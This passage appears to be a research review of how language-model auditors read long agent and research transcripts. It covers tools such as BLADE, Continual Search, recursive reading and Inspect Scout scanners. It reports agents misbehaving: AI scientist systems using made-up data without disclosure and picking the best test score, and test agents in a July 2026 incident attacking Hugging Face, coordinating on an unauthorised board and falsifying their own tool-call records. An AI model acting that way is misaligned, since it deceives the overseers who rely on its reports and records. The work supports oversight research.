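BLADE separates where information came from and how the agent used it. In one run, a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the two presidential birthplaces farthest apart, but the next agent reported Honolulu and Quincy. These steps are linked whether or not the agent read the result correctly, so BLADE checks up to two likely sources for each step and classifies the use of each with labels such as faithful, misread or unverified. Jev then receives the whole run again, along with the links and these findings, and can choose any step.

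Guo and colleagues varied this extra evidence on four groups of runs:

| Evidence added to the whole run | Who&When, Magentic-One | Who&When, short logs | Pro, Magentic-One | Pro, DyLAN |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 24.1% | 50.0% | 78.7% | 52.6% |
| Links only | 27.6% | 51.6% | 78.4% | 53.9% |
| Links and findings, shuffled at random | 25.9% | 52.4% | 76.7% | 52.0% |
| Links and findings | 31.0% | 54.0% | 80.9% | 56.6% |

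Links alone improved results on three groups and slightly worsened them on one. On the short logs, shuffled evidence did slightly better than real links without findings. Checking how agents used their sources added 2.4 to 3.4 points on every group.

### When the graph misses a link

If the graph is missing a link, the trace can stop before it reaches the error. Bakish and colleagues' reader follows links backwards until none explains the failure, then marks the step it has reached as the cause. In the invented record, if the link from the sweep to the helper is missing, the reader marks the sweep, which is still a reasonable answer. If the link from the score to the sweep is missing, it stops at the final report, which is only the symptom.

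Programs and language models miss different links between steps. A ledger built from explicit changes can overlook side effects, as in Huang and Lim's own example, where a read deleted a file. It can also miss imports, because the command `python sweep.py` includes the name of the sweep script but not the helper it loads. A model can recognise such connections, but only if its input includes both ends. In *DeFA*, the model reads one part of a run in full alongside summaries of the others, and it uses those summaries to link distant parts. It would miss the link between the sweep and the helper if the sweep's summary didn't mention the helper.

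The methods differ in how well they can recover from this:

| Method | What happens if the graph or filter misses the critical step |
|---|---|
| DeFA | The final choice can't include it |
| TrajDebug | The model can still name it if it supplies the evidence |
| Adaptive influence graphs | The reader can search the log for it, but starts from the graph |
| TRACE | The model can still find it in the ledger if the ledger lists the event |
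| BLADE | The step remains a candidate, and the model has the whole run |

Despite its restriction, DeFA did well on Who&When. With GLM-5.2, it found the exact step in 52.7% of runs, compared with 43.5% for the best of seven rivals. Most of these runs are short, so few links cross from one part to another. Other evidence favours keeping every step available. In Huang and Lim's test, selecting events by their dependency links lost the true cause in 36% of runs, compared with 7% for direct reading. FALAT, which uses dependencies to discard candidates, came last in Guo and colleagues' comparison.

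BLADE's test with shuffled links comes closest to directly testing a faulty graph. Shuffling lowered scores by between 1.6 and 5.1 points compared with the correct evidence. This loss is modest, but the model could fall back on the whole run. An auditor that depends on the graph because it can't read the whole record well is less protected from faulty links. Bakish and colleagues had no reference graph to check their links against, so the accuracy of those links is unknown. A stricter test would delete one known link between distant steps of a long record and measure how often the auditor still finds the cause.

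## Tests of auditors that search the record with tools

An auditor with tools chooses what to read as it works, whereas most of the methods above fix this before the model starts. The record stays on disk, and the model receives only the task, the location of the files and read-only tools. It can list files, search them for an exact string, open part of a file or run a short script over them. Each result enters the context window, and the model then chooses where to look next.

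In the invented record, an auditor with search tools could start from the reported score, open the sweep script and see the call to `load_eval_data`. One search for that name would lead it to the helper file, 80,000 tokens away, and the path of the test split. The relevant lines total a few hundred tokens. But an auditor that accepts the sweep as normal would never run the search, so it would miss the error.

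Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, tested coding agents with the same long texts either in the prompt or in a file. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to questions about code repositories and the score on counting questions from OOLONG:

| Agent (model) | Code, in prompt | Code, in file | Counting, in prompt | Counting, in file |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
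| Claude Code (Claude Opus 4.1) | 12 | 62 | 40 | 48 |
| OpenCode (GPT-5) | 18 | 64 | 32 | 52 |
| OpenCode (Qwen3-Coder 480B) | 12 | 40 | 36 | 24 |

Some of the repositories, at up to 4.2 million tokens, don't fit in any of these models' context windows, which explains much of the gain on code. The counting inputs have 131,000 tokens and do fit. Two agents did better on them with a file and one did worse, but the test had only 50 questions. The file also reduced Claude Code's average cost per counting question from $3.43 to $0.98.

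A model with only general file tools has to choose its own method of diagnosis. In *From Anomalies to Failures*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built an agent with additional tools for naming the failure, proposing errors and linking each error to the failure. On 100 failed runs, it beat Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex by an average of 9.0 points with lenient scoring and 4.9 with exact scoring. However, Claude Code and Codex had also produced the reference labels, and Yang and colleagues dropped 50 further runs on which the two did not reach agreement. The labels scored 71.5, presumably out of 100, for similarity to human experts' labels, so a lead of five to nine points is hard to interpret.

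### Settling on an explanation too early

An auditor that decides when to stop can stop too soon. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) call it premature commitment when an agent settles early on one interpretation and this prevents a useful revision. The result looks coherent because nothing crashes and the later steps fit the interpretation. The auditor of the failed scheduling run did something similar when, without opening the configuration file, it blamed the agent for giving up after three seconds.

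Mehta and Datta ran a question-answering agent ten times on each of 100 questions and compared the model's internal activations across runs at the fourth step. When the activations were more similar, the runs varied less in length (r = −0.35). Much of this association arose because the runs had read similar documents, and the association disappeared on hard questions. Activations were also about as similar when the agent was consistently wrong as when it was right. Similar activations therefore indicate that an agent has settled, but not whether it settled too early. The experiments did not directly show an agent rejecting evidence that would have corrected it.

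Repeated audits can agree and still all be wrong. On 21 of 94 questions, the agent was wrong in at least 80% of its runs and gave the same wrong answer in at least 60% of them.

Some auditing tools could lead an auditor to settle on an explanation too early. In *TrajAudit* (2026), a model uses the errors from failed tests to identify the most suspicious part of a coding agent's run. An investigator agent receives this preliminary diagnosis and concentrates on that part. This reduces how much the investigator has to read, but if the diagnosis is wrong, it starts with a wrong explanation. The method also needs failed tests, which a research run may not have.

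### Continual Search

Raj and colleagues developed Continual Search to keep an auditor looking after its first answer. The auditor stays in one session for four turns and receives a new instruction each time. A control group, called Passive Continuation, starts from the same first answer but receives only a request to reconsider. On MegaRCA-Mix, the instructions were as follows:

| Turn | Continual Search | Control |
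|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Find the first departure from a correct run, and name the component at fault and the type of failure | The same |
| 2 | Read the trajectory again from the start, derive the answer independently, and keep whichever answer has better evidence | Reconsider and reverify the answer |
| 3 | Open every file on a list of unopened files, and change the answer only to an earlier cause supported by an exact quotation | Reconsider and reverify the answer |
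| 4 | Open whatever is still unopened, under the same rule, and give the final answer | Reconsider and reverify the answer |

The instructions vary with the test. TRAIL stores each trace in a single file and requires a list of errors, so the instructions for later turns tell the auditor to look again at the parts it has read least. The auditor must add new errors to its list and keep the old ones unless it finds a specific reason to drop them. For AgentRx and Who&When, the auditor must identify one decisive step, so it checks whether the agent repaired each candidate error and whether the error led to the failure.

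Unlike the control on MegaRCA-Mix, Continual Search encourages the auditor to search, gives it a list of the files it hasn't opened, and restricts how its answer can change. Raj and colleagues didn't test these parts separately, so the list alone might have been enough.

### Results on MegaRCA-Mix

The 50 failed runs in MegaRCA-Mix come from 19 benchmarks in fields such as software engineering, mathematics and science. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which were also the main auditors. Human annotators labelled the root cause of each failure. The score compares the type of cause the auditor names with the types the annotators accept, so it doesn't measure whether the auditor found the right step. The auditor saw votes from an earlier round of analysis in its first turn, so even its first answer was not unaided.

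The table also includes TRAIL and 33 runs from TELBench, two other tests with long records.

| Test | Auditor | First answer | Control, turn 4 | Continual Search, turn 4 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MegaRCA-Mix, F1 | Opus 4.8 | 0.471 | 0.479 | 0.608 |
| MegaRCA-Mix, F1 | GPT-5.5 | 0.356 | 0.569 | 0.569 |
| TRAIL, joint accuracy | Opus 4.8 | 13.3% | 13.5% | 15.2% |
| TRAIL, joint accuracy | GPT-5.5 | 14.3% | 17.0% | 20.7% |
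| TRAIL, category F1 | Opus 4.8 | 0.482 | 0.488 | 0.543 |
| TRAIL, category F1 | GPT-5.5 | 0.429 | 0.459 | 0.494 |
| TELBench, first error | Opus 4.8 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 15.2% |
| TELBench, first error | GPT-5.5 | 18.2% | 21.2% | 24.2% |

On MegaRCA-Mix, Opus 4.8 hardly benefited from reconsidering its answer but improved considerably with Continual Search. GPT-5.5 improved by 0.213 with either method. Perhaps being asked to reconsider was enough to make GPT-5.5 search further, or perhaps it had already read the evidence and judged it too hastily. Raj and colleagues report what Opus opened but not what GPT-5.5 opened, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

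The samples are small. For two independent groups of 50 runs, the margin of error on the difference between 0.479 and 0.608 would be up to 0.19. The real margin is probably smaller, because both conditions used the same runs and first answers. On TELBench, Opus's gain is two runs, and GPT-5.5's advantage over the control is one run.

### How much the auditor reads

On MegaRCA-Mix, Opus had opened an average of 70.5% of the relevant files by its first answer. With Continual Search, the average rose to 95.2% by turn 3 and 98.5% by turn 4, compared with 75.6% in the control. This increase is unsurprising because the third instruction lists the unopened files. Surprisingly, Opus had opened the main trajectory in only 38 of the 50 runs by turn 2. In the other 12, it apparently relied on other files and the earlier votes.

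On TRAIL, Opus read about 20,000 tokens of distinct text before its first answer. By turn 4, it had read 24,000 with Continual Search and 21,000 in the control. The 24,000 tokens are about a quarter of a typical trace and a much smaller share of the longest ones. These shares somewhat understate how much Opus read, because repeated text counts toward the trace's length but not toward the amount read. The count also leaves out any text that Opus saw only through searches or scripts, not its reading tool.

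Reading four thousand additional tokens per trace, and reasoning about them, raised category F1 from 0.482 to 0.543. This suggests that choosing the right passages matters more than reading most of the trace.

### TRAIL in 2026

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, using file tools, correctly named both the location and the type of 13% to 14% of TRAIL's errors in a single pass. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the whole trace in its prompt, had a weighted score of about 16% in 2025. The two tests may have averaged their results differently, but they give no sign that newer models with file tools find many more errors in one pass.

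Raj and colleagues repeated the Opus test three times, each time from the first turn. Over all four runs, joint accuracy averaged 13.8% for the first answer, 14.2% for the control and 18.0% for Continual Search. Category F1 averaged 0.465, 0.477 and 0.524, respectively. Continual Search beat the control on both measures in every run.

Part of the gain in joint accuracy comes from how TRAIL calculates it. The score is the share of real errors that the auditor reports, with no penalty for false reports, so an auditor that keeps its old reports and adds new ones can hardly score lower. Category F1 penalises wrong types of error, so its increase is better evidence of improvement. But it ignores location, so the auditor could still be reporting errors in the wrong spans.

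A stronger or more expensive model didn't clearly help. With Continual Search, the mid-range Claude Sonnet 5 scored a category F1 of 0.505, compared with 0.498 for Claude Fable 5, at about 64% of the cost. Opus 4.8 scored 0.543 at maximum reasoning effort and about 0.505 at the low and high settings. But four repeated runs of Opus 4.8 at maximum effort ranged from 0.505 to 0.543, so the differences between models and settings could be chance.

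### Why repeated votes did worse

Another way to use more computation is to run several independent audits and take a vote. Raj and colleagues compared this with Continual Search on TRAIL, using either four readings by the same model or one reading each by GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6:

| Method | Category F1, Opus 4.8 | Category F1, GPT-5.5 | Cost per trace, Opus 4.8 | Cost per trace, GPT-5.5 |
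|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One reading | 0.482 | 0.429 | $1.59 | $2.22 |
| Vote of four readings | 0.430 | 0.383 | $6.52 | $8.65 |
| Continual Search | 0.543 | 0.494 | $3.43 | $5.83 |

The panel of four different models scored 0.431 and cost $4.73 per trace. Voting across four readings by one model cost more than Continual Search and did worse than a single reading.

Raj and colleagues argue that independent readings don't recover the evidence that a single reading misses. This explains why voting didn't help, but not why it did harm. The voting rule itself is probably to blame. TRAIL asks for a list of errors, and a majority vote removes any error that only one or two readings found. Suppose each reading finds a certain error with probability 0.3, independently of the others. The probability that at least three of the four find it is

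4 × 0.3³ × 0.7 + 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.08.

Voting would reduce the chance of reporting this error from 30% to 8%, even though at least one of the four readings finds it 76% of the time. Voting also removes false alarms, but that helps little when the main problem is missed errors. Combining all four lists and checking each entry against the record would avoid discarding correct findings, but it would require more checking.

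### Very long and very short records

Raj and colleagues also divided the runs of each test into thirds by log size. On MegaRCA-Mix, TRAIL and TELBench, Opus did worse as the logs grew, with or without Continual Search. In the largest third of MegaRCA-Mix and of TELBench, Continual Search scored no better than the first answer. It still helped in the largest third of TRAIL, where the median log size is 2.6 megabytes, so log size alone doesn't determine when Continual Search stops helping.

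By turn 4, Opus had opened an average of 98.5% of the files across all 50 runs, so the average for the largest third of MegaRCA-Mix must have been at least 95%. Unopened files therefore can't explain the result in that third. But a file apparently counts as opened even if the auditor reads only part of it, so Opus may have missed the decisive lines. It may also have read them without recognising their importance. Controlled tests found both problems with long inputs.

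On short logs, further turns usually did harm. The table gives the number of runs with the correct step:

| Test | Auditor | First answer | Control | Continual Search |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AgentRx (29 runs) | Opus 4.8 | 12 | 11 | 11 |
| AgentRx (29 runs) | GPT-5.5 | 9 | 10 | 7 |
| Who&When (126 runs) | Opus 4.8 | 47 | 44 | 44 |
| Who&When (126 runs) | GPT-5.5 | 65 | 62 | 55 |

These logs are so short that the auditor has usually read everything before its first answer. Raj and colleagues think that further instructions then only pressure it to change that answer. The rule for changing answers may make the results worse. From turn 3, the auditor can switch only to an earlier step, so any change to a correct answer makes it wrong, and an answer that is already too early can't be corrected.

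An auditing program could avoid some of this by continuing only while relevant files remain unread. That wouldn't help with very large records, where the auditor can open nearly every file and still miss the cause.

### Finding faults in the test instead of the agent

A run can fail because of a faulty test, for example if the grader checks for something the instructions didn't ask for. Raj and colleagues measured how often Opus recognised such defects in MegaRCA-Mix. Every defect it reported was real (precision 1.00), but its recall was only 0.05 in the first turn and 0.50 from turn 2 onwards. A specialised tool for auditing benchmarks had a recall of 0.83, but about half of its reports were wrong (precision 0.51).

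These figures imply only about 20 defective runs, of which Opus identified one at first and about ten later. All the improvement came in turn 2, before the auditor received the list of unopened files. Raj and colleagues give no results for the control in this test, so a simple request to reconsider might have worked just as well.

These results suggest using a tool-based auditor to find problems in research, but not to certify that there are none. A defect that Opus reports after a second look is probably worth investigating, but a report of no defects is little evidence that none exist.

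### Recursive reading

An auditor that opens files one by one still collects everything it reads in one context window. Zhang and colleagues avoid this with recursive language models, in which a model writes code that divides a text and calls a model on the parts. The procedure has five steps:

1. A program stores the text as a variable in an interactive Python session. The model sees only its length, a short extract from the beginning and instructions for accessing the rest.
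2. The model writes code to search the text, cut it up or print parts of it.
3. The code can call a language model on any part, including from within a loop, and save the answers in variables.
4. The model sees only a shortened version of whatever the code prints, so its own context stays small.
5. The model repeats this until it stores a final answer.

The recursion depth is the number of levels of calls from one model to another. At depth 0, the model can use code but can't call another model. At depth 1, it can call ordinary models, and at greater depths the called models can start Python sessions and make their own calls.

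For the invented record, the model could write a loop that prompts another model to list the data-loading functions in each file, then match the function names with the scripts that call them. This would connect the helper with the sweep without putting both files in one context, but only if the model already suspected a data-loading error.

*Insights Generator* (2026) uses a related design for trace collections too large for any context window. Its agents read the traces only through a Python session. They propose a pattern, such as code that runs without errors but implements the wrong mathematical model, and then check how often it occurs across the whole collection.

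### Accuracy with and without recursion

Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*, a study from Apple, repeated three of the original tests. The table gives the scores for GPT-5, which delegated its calls to the smaller GPT-5-mini:

| Test (input length in tokens) | Text in prompt | Depth 0, original | Depth 1, original | Depth 0, repeat | Depth 1, repeat |
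|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Questions about code (23K–4.2M) | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 65.2 | 59.5 |
| Web research (6M–11M) | 0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 89.7 | 86.0 |
| Counting (131K) | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 50.5 | 53.0 |
| Comparing pairs of entries (32K) | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | Not tested | Not tested |

Both studies found that code helps a great deal with texts too long for the context window. The benefit of calling other models is less certain. On the counting test, calls added 20 points in the original study but only 2.5 in the repetition. On the questions about code, calls raised GPT-5's score by 4 points in the original study and lowered it by about 6 in the repetition. Qwen3-Coder's result on these questions also reversed, from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 6. Each of these two tests has only 50 questions, so reversals of this size could be due to chance.

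The strongest evidence for recursion comes from the pairs test, which requires comparing almost every entry with every other. GPT-5's score rose from 43.9 at depth 0 to 76.0 at depth 3, while Claude Code with the text in a file scored 6.5. An audit for selective reporting requires similar comparisons. But the pairs test has only 20 questions, and Alizadeh and colleagues did not repeat it.

They also found that recursion often did worse than direct reading when the text fitted in the context window, and that it was less effective on questions that require understanding the text broadly instead of searching it. Choosing among several attempts helped more. Their method runs eight attempts, keeps those with the most common answer, and chooses one based on the model's stated confidence and the length of its reasoning. Without any calls to other models, this raised GPT-5's score on the questions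 about code from 65.2 to 74.1. Agreement between attempts may be more useful here than in the TRAIL vote because each question has one answer, whereas the TRAIL vote could remove correct entries from a list.

### Costs and failures of recursive reading

The cost of recursive reading varies widely. On the counting test, Zhang and colleagues paid an average of $0.14 per question for GPT-5 with the text in its prompt, compared with $0.43 for recursive reading at depth 1 and $1.10 at depth 2, where the standard deviation was $3.25. Across the tests, the median recursive run was cheaper than the median direct reading, but a few runs in which the model struggled to find an answer raised the average. Recursive reading was also slow because the calls ran one after another.

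Errors in the model's code can spread through the levels. Qwen3-Coder often made syntax errors, and its score on the counting test fell from 48 at depth 1 to 26 at depth 2. How a model first divides the text also affects its final score, although models often recover from a poor first split.

Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, tested the method with two other models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2:

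| Test | Model | Text in prompt | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Finding one planted fact | DeepSeek V3.2 | 100 | 85 | 70 |
| Finding one planted fact | Kimi K2 | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Counting | DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| Counting | Kimi K2 | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |

DeepSeek's improvement from 0 to 42.1 is a poor measure of how well it read the text because, according to Wang, it had found the answers in an early run that scored zero but had written long explanations instead of using the required format. Kimi, which had no such problem, lost more than 26 points with recursion. The counting texts had at most about 65,000 tokens, so the models could have read each one directly. Each result comes from a single run of 20 questions, so a 15-point difference on the planted facts is only three questions.

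DeepSeek took an average of 3.6 seconds to find a planted fact directly, 89 seconds at depth 1 and 345 seconds at depth 2, an increase much too large to be due to chance. On one counting question, it spent more than 12 minutes checking answers it already had. Kimi sometimes returned lines of code instead of the answer the code would have printed.

In another case, DeepSeek had to find the "magic numbers" planted in a text. At depth 2, it ignored the text and listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics, which it had learned in training. Requiring an exact quotation for every finding, as TrajDebug does for contradictions, would let a program catch answers like this one.

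## Reports from audits of actual research and agent runs

Research groups and government institutes already use language models to read long records, often because they need to know what happened in particular runs. These audits involve more text and less preparation than most of the tests above, and the auditors usually have no list of the true errors.

### Auditing two AI scientist systems

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* examines Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that carry out research from the first idea to the finished paper. The researchers looked for four flaws:

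- Inappropriate benchmark selection: the system chooses datasets on which good results are easy.
- Data leakage: information from the test data gets into training.
- Metric misuse: the system reports the measures that make its results look best.
- Post-hoc selection bias: the system reports only the experiment with the best test score.

Both systems had to write programs that decide whether a row of coloured shapes obeys a hidden rule. The researchers invented this task so that no model could have seen it in training. To test for leakage, they secretly gave 20% or 30% of the test examples the wrong label. A program that had learned the rule perfectly would then score only about 80% or 70%.

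The AI Scientist v2 reported a score of 97% or more in four of its 20 runs. In those runs, it had used only part of the data or made up its own, and its papers did not always mention this. Agent Laboratory also used partial or made-up data in two runs and mentioned it in neither paper. One of these runs scored 66%, below the ceiling of 70%, so the score did not look suspicious. An auditor could tell only from the rest of the record that the system had made its own dataset, supposedly to speed up training.

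Both systems also made much the same mistake as the agent in the invented record. The researchers gave each system's experiment-selection component five finished experiments, then reversed their test scores so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that experiment before the reversal, but chose it in 49% of 200 trials afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%.

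The researchers then tested whether a language model could find the four flaws. For each flaw, they assembled 200 projects, 100 with the flaw and 100 without. The auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, received the task description, the paper and a short list of signs to look for. In one condition it also received logs and code. It had to answer yes or no and give its reasons. In the table, false alarms are the share of projects the auditor flagged among those without the flaw.

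| Flaw | Accuracy, paper alone | F1, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | F1, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Benchmark selection | 57.5% | 0.61 | 72.5% | 0.76 | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 0.46 | 80.0% | 0.81 | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 0.45 | 73.5% | 0.74 | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 0.41 | 70.0% | 0.69 | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 0.48 | 74.0% | 0.75 | 30% |

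With the paper alone, the auditor did little better than chance, flagging 47% of the projects with a flaw and 44% of those without. With logs and code, it found 78% of the flaws, but false alarms would be a serious problem in practice, where flaws may be rarer than in this test. If one project in ten had a certain flaw, fewer than a quarter of the auditor's reports of it would be correct. If the checks err independently, running all four on a flawless project would raise at least one false alarm 77% of the time.

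The improvement is real but less certain than the paper claims. The paper reports p-values below one in ten million for all four flaws, but the published accuracies support p-values that low only for data leakage. For benchmark selection, the rise in accuracy from 57.5% to 72.5% gives a p-value of about 0.01 after correction for four tests.

Some of the improvement may also come from how the researchers made the examples. Data leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the systems' own projects, so the researchers inserted them by hand. For leakage, they changed the code so that the training data included the test data, and edited the logs to match. If they left the paper unchanged, it showed no sign of the flaw, and an auditor without the code could only guess. Accuracy rose by 34.5 and 24.5 points for these two flaws, compared with 15 and 16.5 points for the others. Inserted errors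 can also be easier to recognise than natural ones, as Xu and Gao found in agent traces.

The published prompt for post-hoc selection may contain a mistake, because it ends by asking whether the paper involves data leakage. If the auditor received this version, its accuracy on post-hoc selection, the lowest of the four, could be lower than it would have been with the correct question.

### Why a longer record helped

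These results are compatible with the finding that longer inputs make models read worse. In the controlled tests, the short input already contained the answer, and the researchers added only irrelevant text. In these audits, the logs and code contained evidence missing from the paper, so adding them can help even if the model reads each page less reliably.

The task was also easier than an open-ended audit. Each prompt named one flaw and listed three or four signs of it, and the auditor didn't have to locate the error. For post-hoc selection, the prompt paired each experiment's code with its log, so the auditor didn't have to match them.

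The paper doesn't state how long the logs were or how the researchers fitted them into the context window. It says only that the auditor received the "necessary trace logs", which suggests that someone selected them. The results are therefore good evidence that an auditor needs logs and code, but not that a model can find the same flaws in a complete record of a million tokens.

### Reading the record of the Hugging Face incident

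In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face and coordinated through an unauthorised message board. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, studying what the agents had done and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they read the record.

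By the last visit, the investigators had about 1,300 agent transcripts, many of them several million tokens long, in addition to the 70,000 messages and files. Even if the transcripts averaged only one million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 working years to read them once.

Agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol therefore did most of the reading, in three stages:

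1. A model read every context window of every transcript, looking for one kind of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people. It listed the most relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5.
2. An analysis agent read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, looked up some of the transcripts and wrote a report.
3. The investigators read selected messages and passages themselves and checked as many of the agents' claims as they could.

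They ran twelve such sweeps on the final set of transcripts, each for a different behaviour. The whole investigation used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided.

The sweeps covered each context window separately, so the investigators needed another way to connect events across transcripts. For each window, a model picked out the five most important messages the agent had written and the ten most important it had read, and summarised what they meant in context. Matching the written messages against the read ones linked senders to readers. This method links a message only if the model picks it out as important in both the sender's window and the reader's.

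The investigators could partly check some of their work against known answers. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so they estimated these from places where an agent had learned the time. To test this method, they hid about 139,000 known times, one by one, and estimated each from the known times around it. The median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours, in a part of a transcript with few known times.

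To check whether any transcripts were missing, the investigators drew 100 random messages and had an agent search for the action that produced each one. It found the exact action for 93 messages and a likely author for six more. This suggests that the dataset included nearly all the relevant agents, but it doesn't show whether the auditors noticed everything important those agents did.

### What the later visits found

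Each visit changed the investigators' understanding of the incident, partly because they reread the record and partly because OpenAI gave them more of it. They started with about 80 transcripts, had about 285 by the end of the first visit, and received the large set only on the third. Their improved understanding is therefore weaker evidence that repeated search helps than the tests of Continual Search are, because the record stayed the same in those tests.

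Some misses did come from the reading itself. During the second visit, an analysis agent tried to identify who wrote 15 messages about the attack. It found three of the authors in the 285 transcripts. A more detailed search by OpenAI later found six, so the agent had missed at least half of them.

A sweep for deception also missed that some agents had falsified the records of their own tool calls. The investigators discovered this through follow-up analysis on the third visit, then ran a sweep specifically for tampering. Further analysis of that sweep's results confirmed falsified calls in 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, but METR knows of several cases it missed. The falsifications it found were small and obvious tests. An auditor with only the transcript might be unable to detect a more careful falsification, so auditing an agent that has a motive to cheat also requires records the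 agent could not change.

Until the third visit, the investigators believed that "PHASEONE" meant the first phase of a joint project. It was the name of an agent that was one of the main organisers.

The analysis agents also made mistakes that took the investigators some time to catch. One left a large amount of data out of an early figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had described a harmful action as harmless, and the summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent reviewed the case and suggested that the first had overstated its seriousness.

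This bias is especially worrying because GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models involved in the incident. METR found no sign that it had lied in its analysis but could not rule this out. A model from another developer might have been a useful check, though it could have made similar mistakes.

The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators didn't have time to read much of the output from several sweeps. METR believes that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, but that the investigation would have been impossible in six days without the agents.

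### Scanners for thousands of transcripts

Organisations that test AI models now routinely read transcripts. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes examining 6,390 of them for refusals, faulty tool use and other problems. Its American counterpart, CAISI, used models to check transcripts for cheating because people could not have read them all.

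AISI worked with the developer Meridian Labs on Inspect Scout, an open-source program for auditing agent transcripts. It runs automated checks called scanners, each of which looks for one thing in every transcript, using either text search or a language model. METR's *Running Scout Scans* lists scanners for broken test environments, reward hacking (getting a good score by a trick) and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly).

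If the messages exceed the model's context window, Scout divides them into segments of up to 80% of the available context and asks the same question about each one, according to Meridian Labs' *Multi Agent*. With a million-token model, the invented record would fit into one segment, but the longest trace in TRAIL would need ten, so a cause and its symptom could end up in different segments. Users can also restrict a scan to the last part of a run, after a summary replaced the agent's earlier context. This leaves less to read but could exclude both the rule and the helper from an audit of the invented record.

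According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, the function that prepares messages for a custom scanner leaves out system messages by default. These often contain the agent's standing instructions. If the rule about validation data were in a system message, the auditor could read the whole sweep without knowing that it broke a rule.

Scout numbers the messages to make findings easier to check. The model cites these numbers in its explanation, and Scout turns them into references to the original messages. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) notes that scanners sometimes report things that are clearly not in the transcript, and the references help a person catch these errors. They don't help a person find what the scanner missed.

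For that reason, Dubois and colleagues recommend comparing a scanner's answers with human labels on a sample that includes transcripts it didn't flag. Ideally, the labellers don't know the scanner's answers. Scout can calculate how well the answers and labels agree. Changing the scanner's model calls for a new comparison, because another model may interpret the same instructions differently.

Their worked example is a scanner for refusals in cybersecurity tests. They started with a text search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", which found a few cases but missed refusals that were worded differently. They replaced it with a language model that sorts transcripts into four categories, from an honest attempt to a persistent refusal. In early trials, the model sometimes continued the cybersecurity task instead of classifying the transcript, so they made the prompt clearer.

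Dubois and colleagues generally advise dividing long transcripts, but they kept these whole because an agent can refuse at first and comply later. How much of a transcript to examine at once therefore depends on the question. A single tool call is enough to identify a timeout, but inconsistent behaviour may be visible only across a whole run. They describe much of their advice as current practice that still needs systematic testing.

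A scanner can also point to faults outside the agent. In AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests, error messages contained a file path with the word "benchmark", from which the agents could have inferred that they were being tested. Dubois and colleagues report that this was discovered only later, and credit the group behind Docent, a transcript-reading tool from the research organisation Transluce.

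*From Scores to Process Evidence*, the abstract of a keynote at ICML 2026, describes a procedure called Automated Information Triage. Experts first decide what a test is supposed to show, what counts as success, and which milestones and files matter. Scanners and language models then extract the key decisions, write a narrative of the run, and link the evidence to its source. For the invented record, an expert could list "which data did the sweep use?" as a question at the start, which would make the helper file relevant before any model had read it.

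The abstract doesn't explain how the method divides long runs or compare the method with human readers. It lists the validity of the extracted signals as an open question. The method is a sensible way to organise expert review, but there is no published evidence yet that it helps reviewers find more errors.

### Estimating what an audit missed

Reports from real audits can show that a method is practical and reveal ways it fails. They can't give a miss rate for errors in general, because nobody knows how many errors the record contains. Even the count of what auditors found can depend on how the question is worded. METR's final sweep found that at least 20% of the agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts, whereas earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%.

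Reading a sample of unflagged transcripts, as Dubois and colleagues recommend, puts an upper limit on how many transcripts with a given kind of error a scanner missed, but the limit is often weak. Suppose a scanner flags 50 of 1,250 transcripts, all correctly, and people then read 100 of the other 1,200 without finding the error. With 95% confidence, up to about 3% of the unflagged transcripts, or 36, could still contain the error, so the scanner's recall could be as low as 50 / 86, or 58%. This assumes that the readers missed nothing, which is doubtful for transcripts of several million tokens.

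A second independent audit gives another estimate of the total number of errors. If one auditor finds 20 errors and another finds 15, with 10 in common, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The auditors have found 25 of these between them, which leaves an estimated five undiscovered. But the formula assumes that every error is equally easy to find and that one auditor's misses are unrelated to the other's. Language models probably overlook many of the same inconspicuous details, so the overlap will be too large and the estimated total too low.

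Auditors could also insert known errors into a copy of the record and count how many a model finds. This measures recall directly, but only for errors that someone thought to insert.
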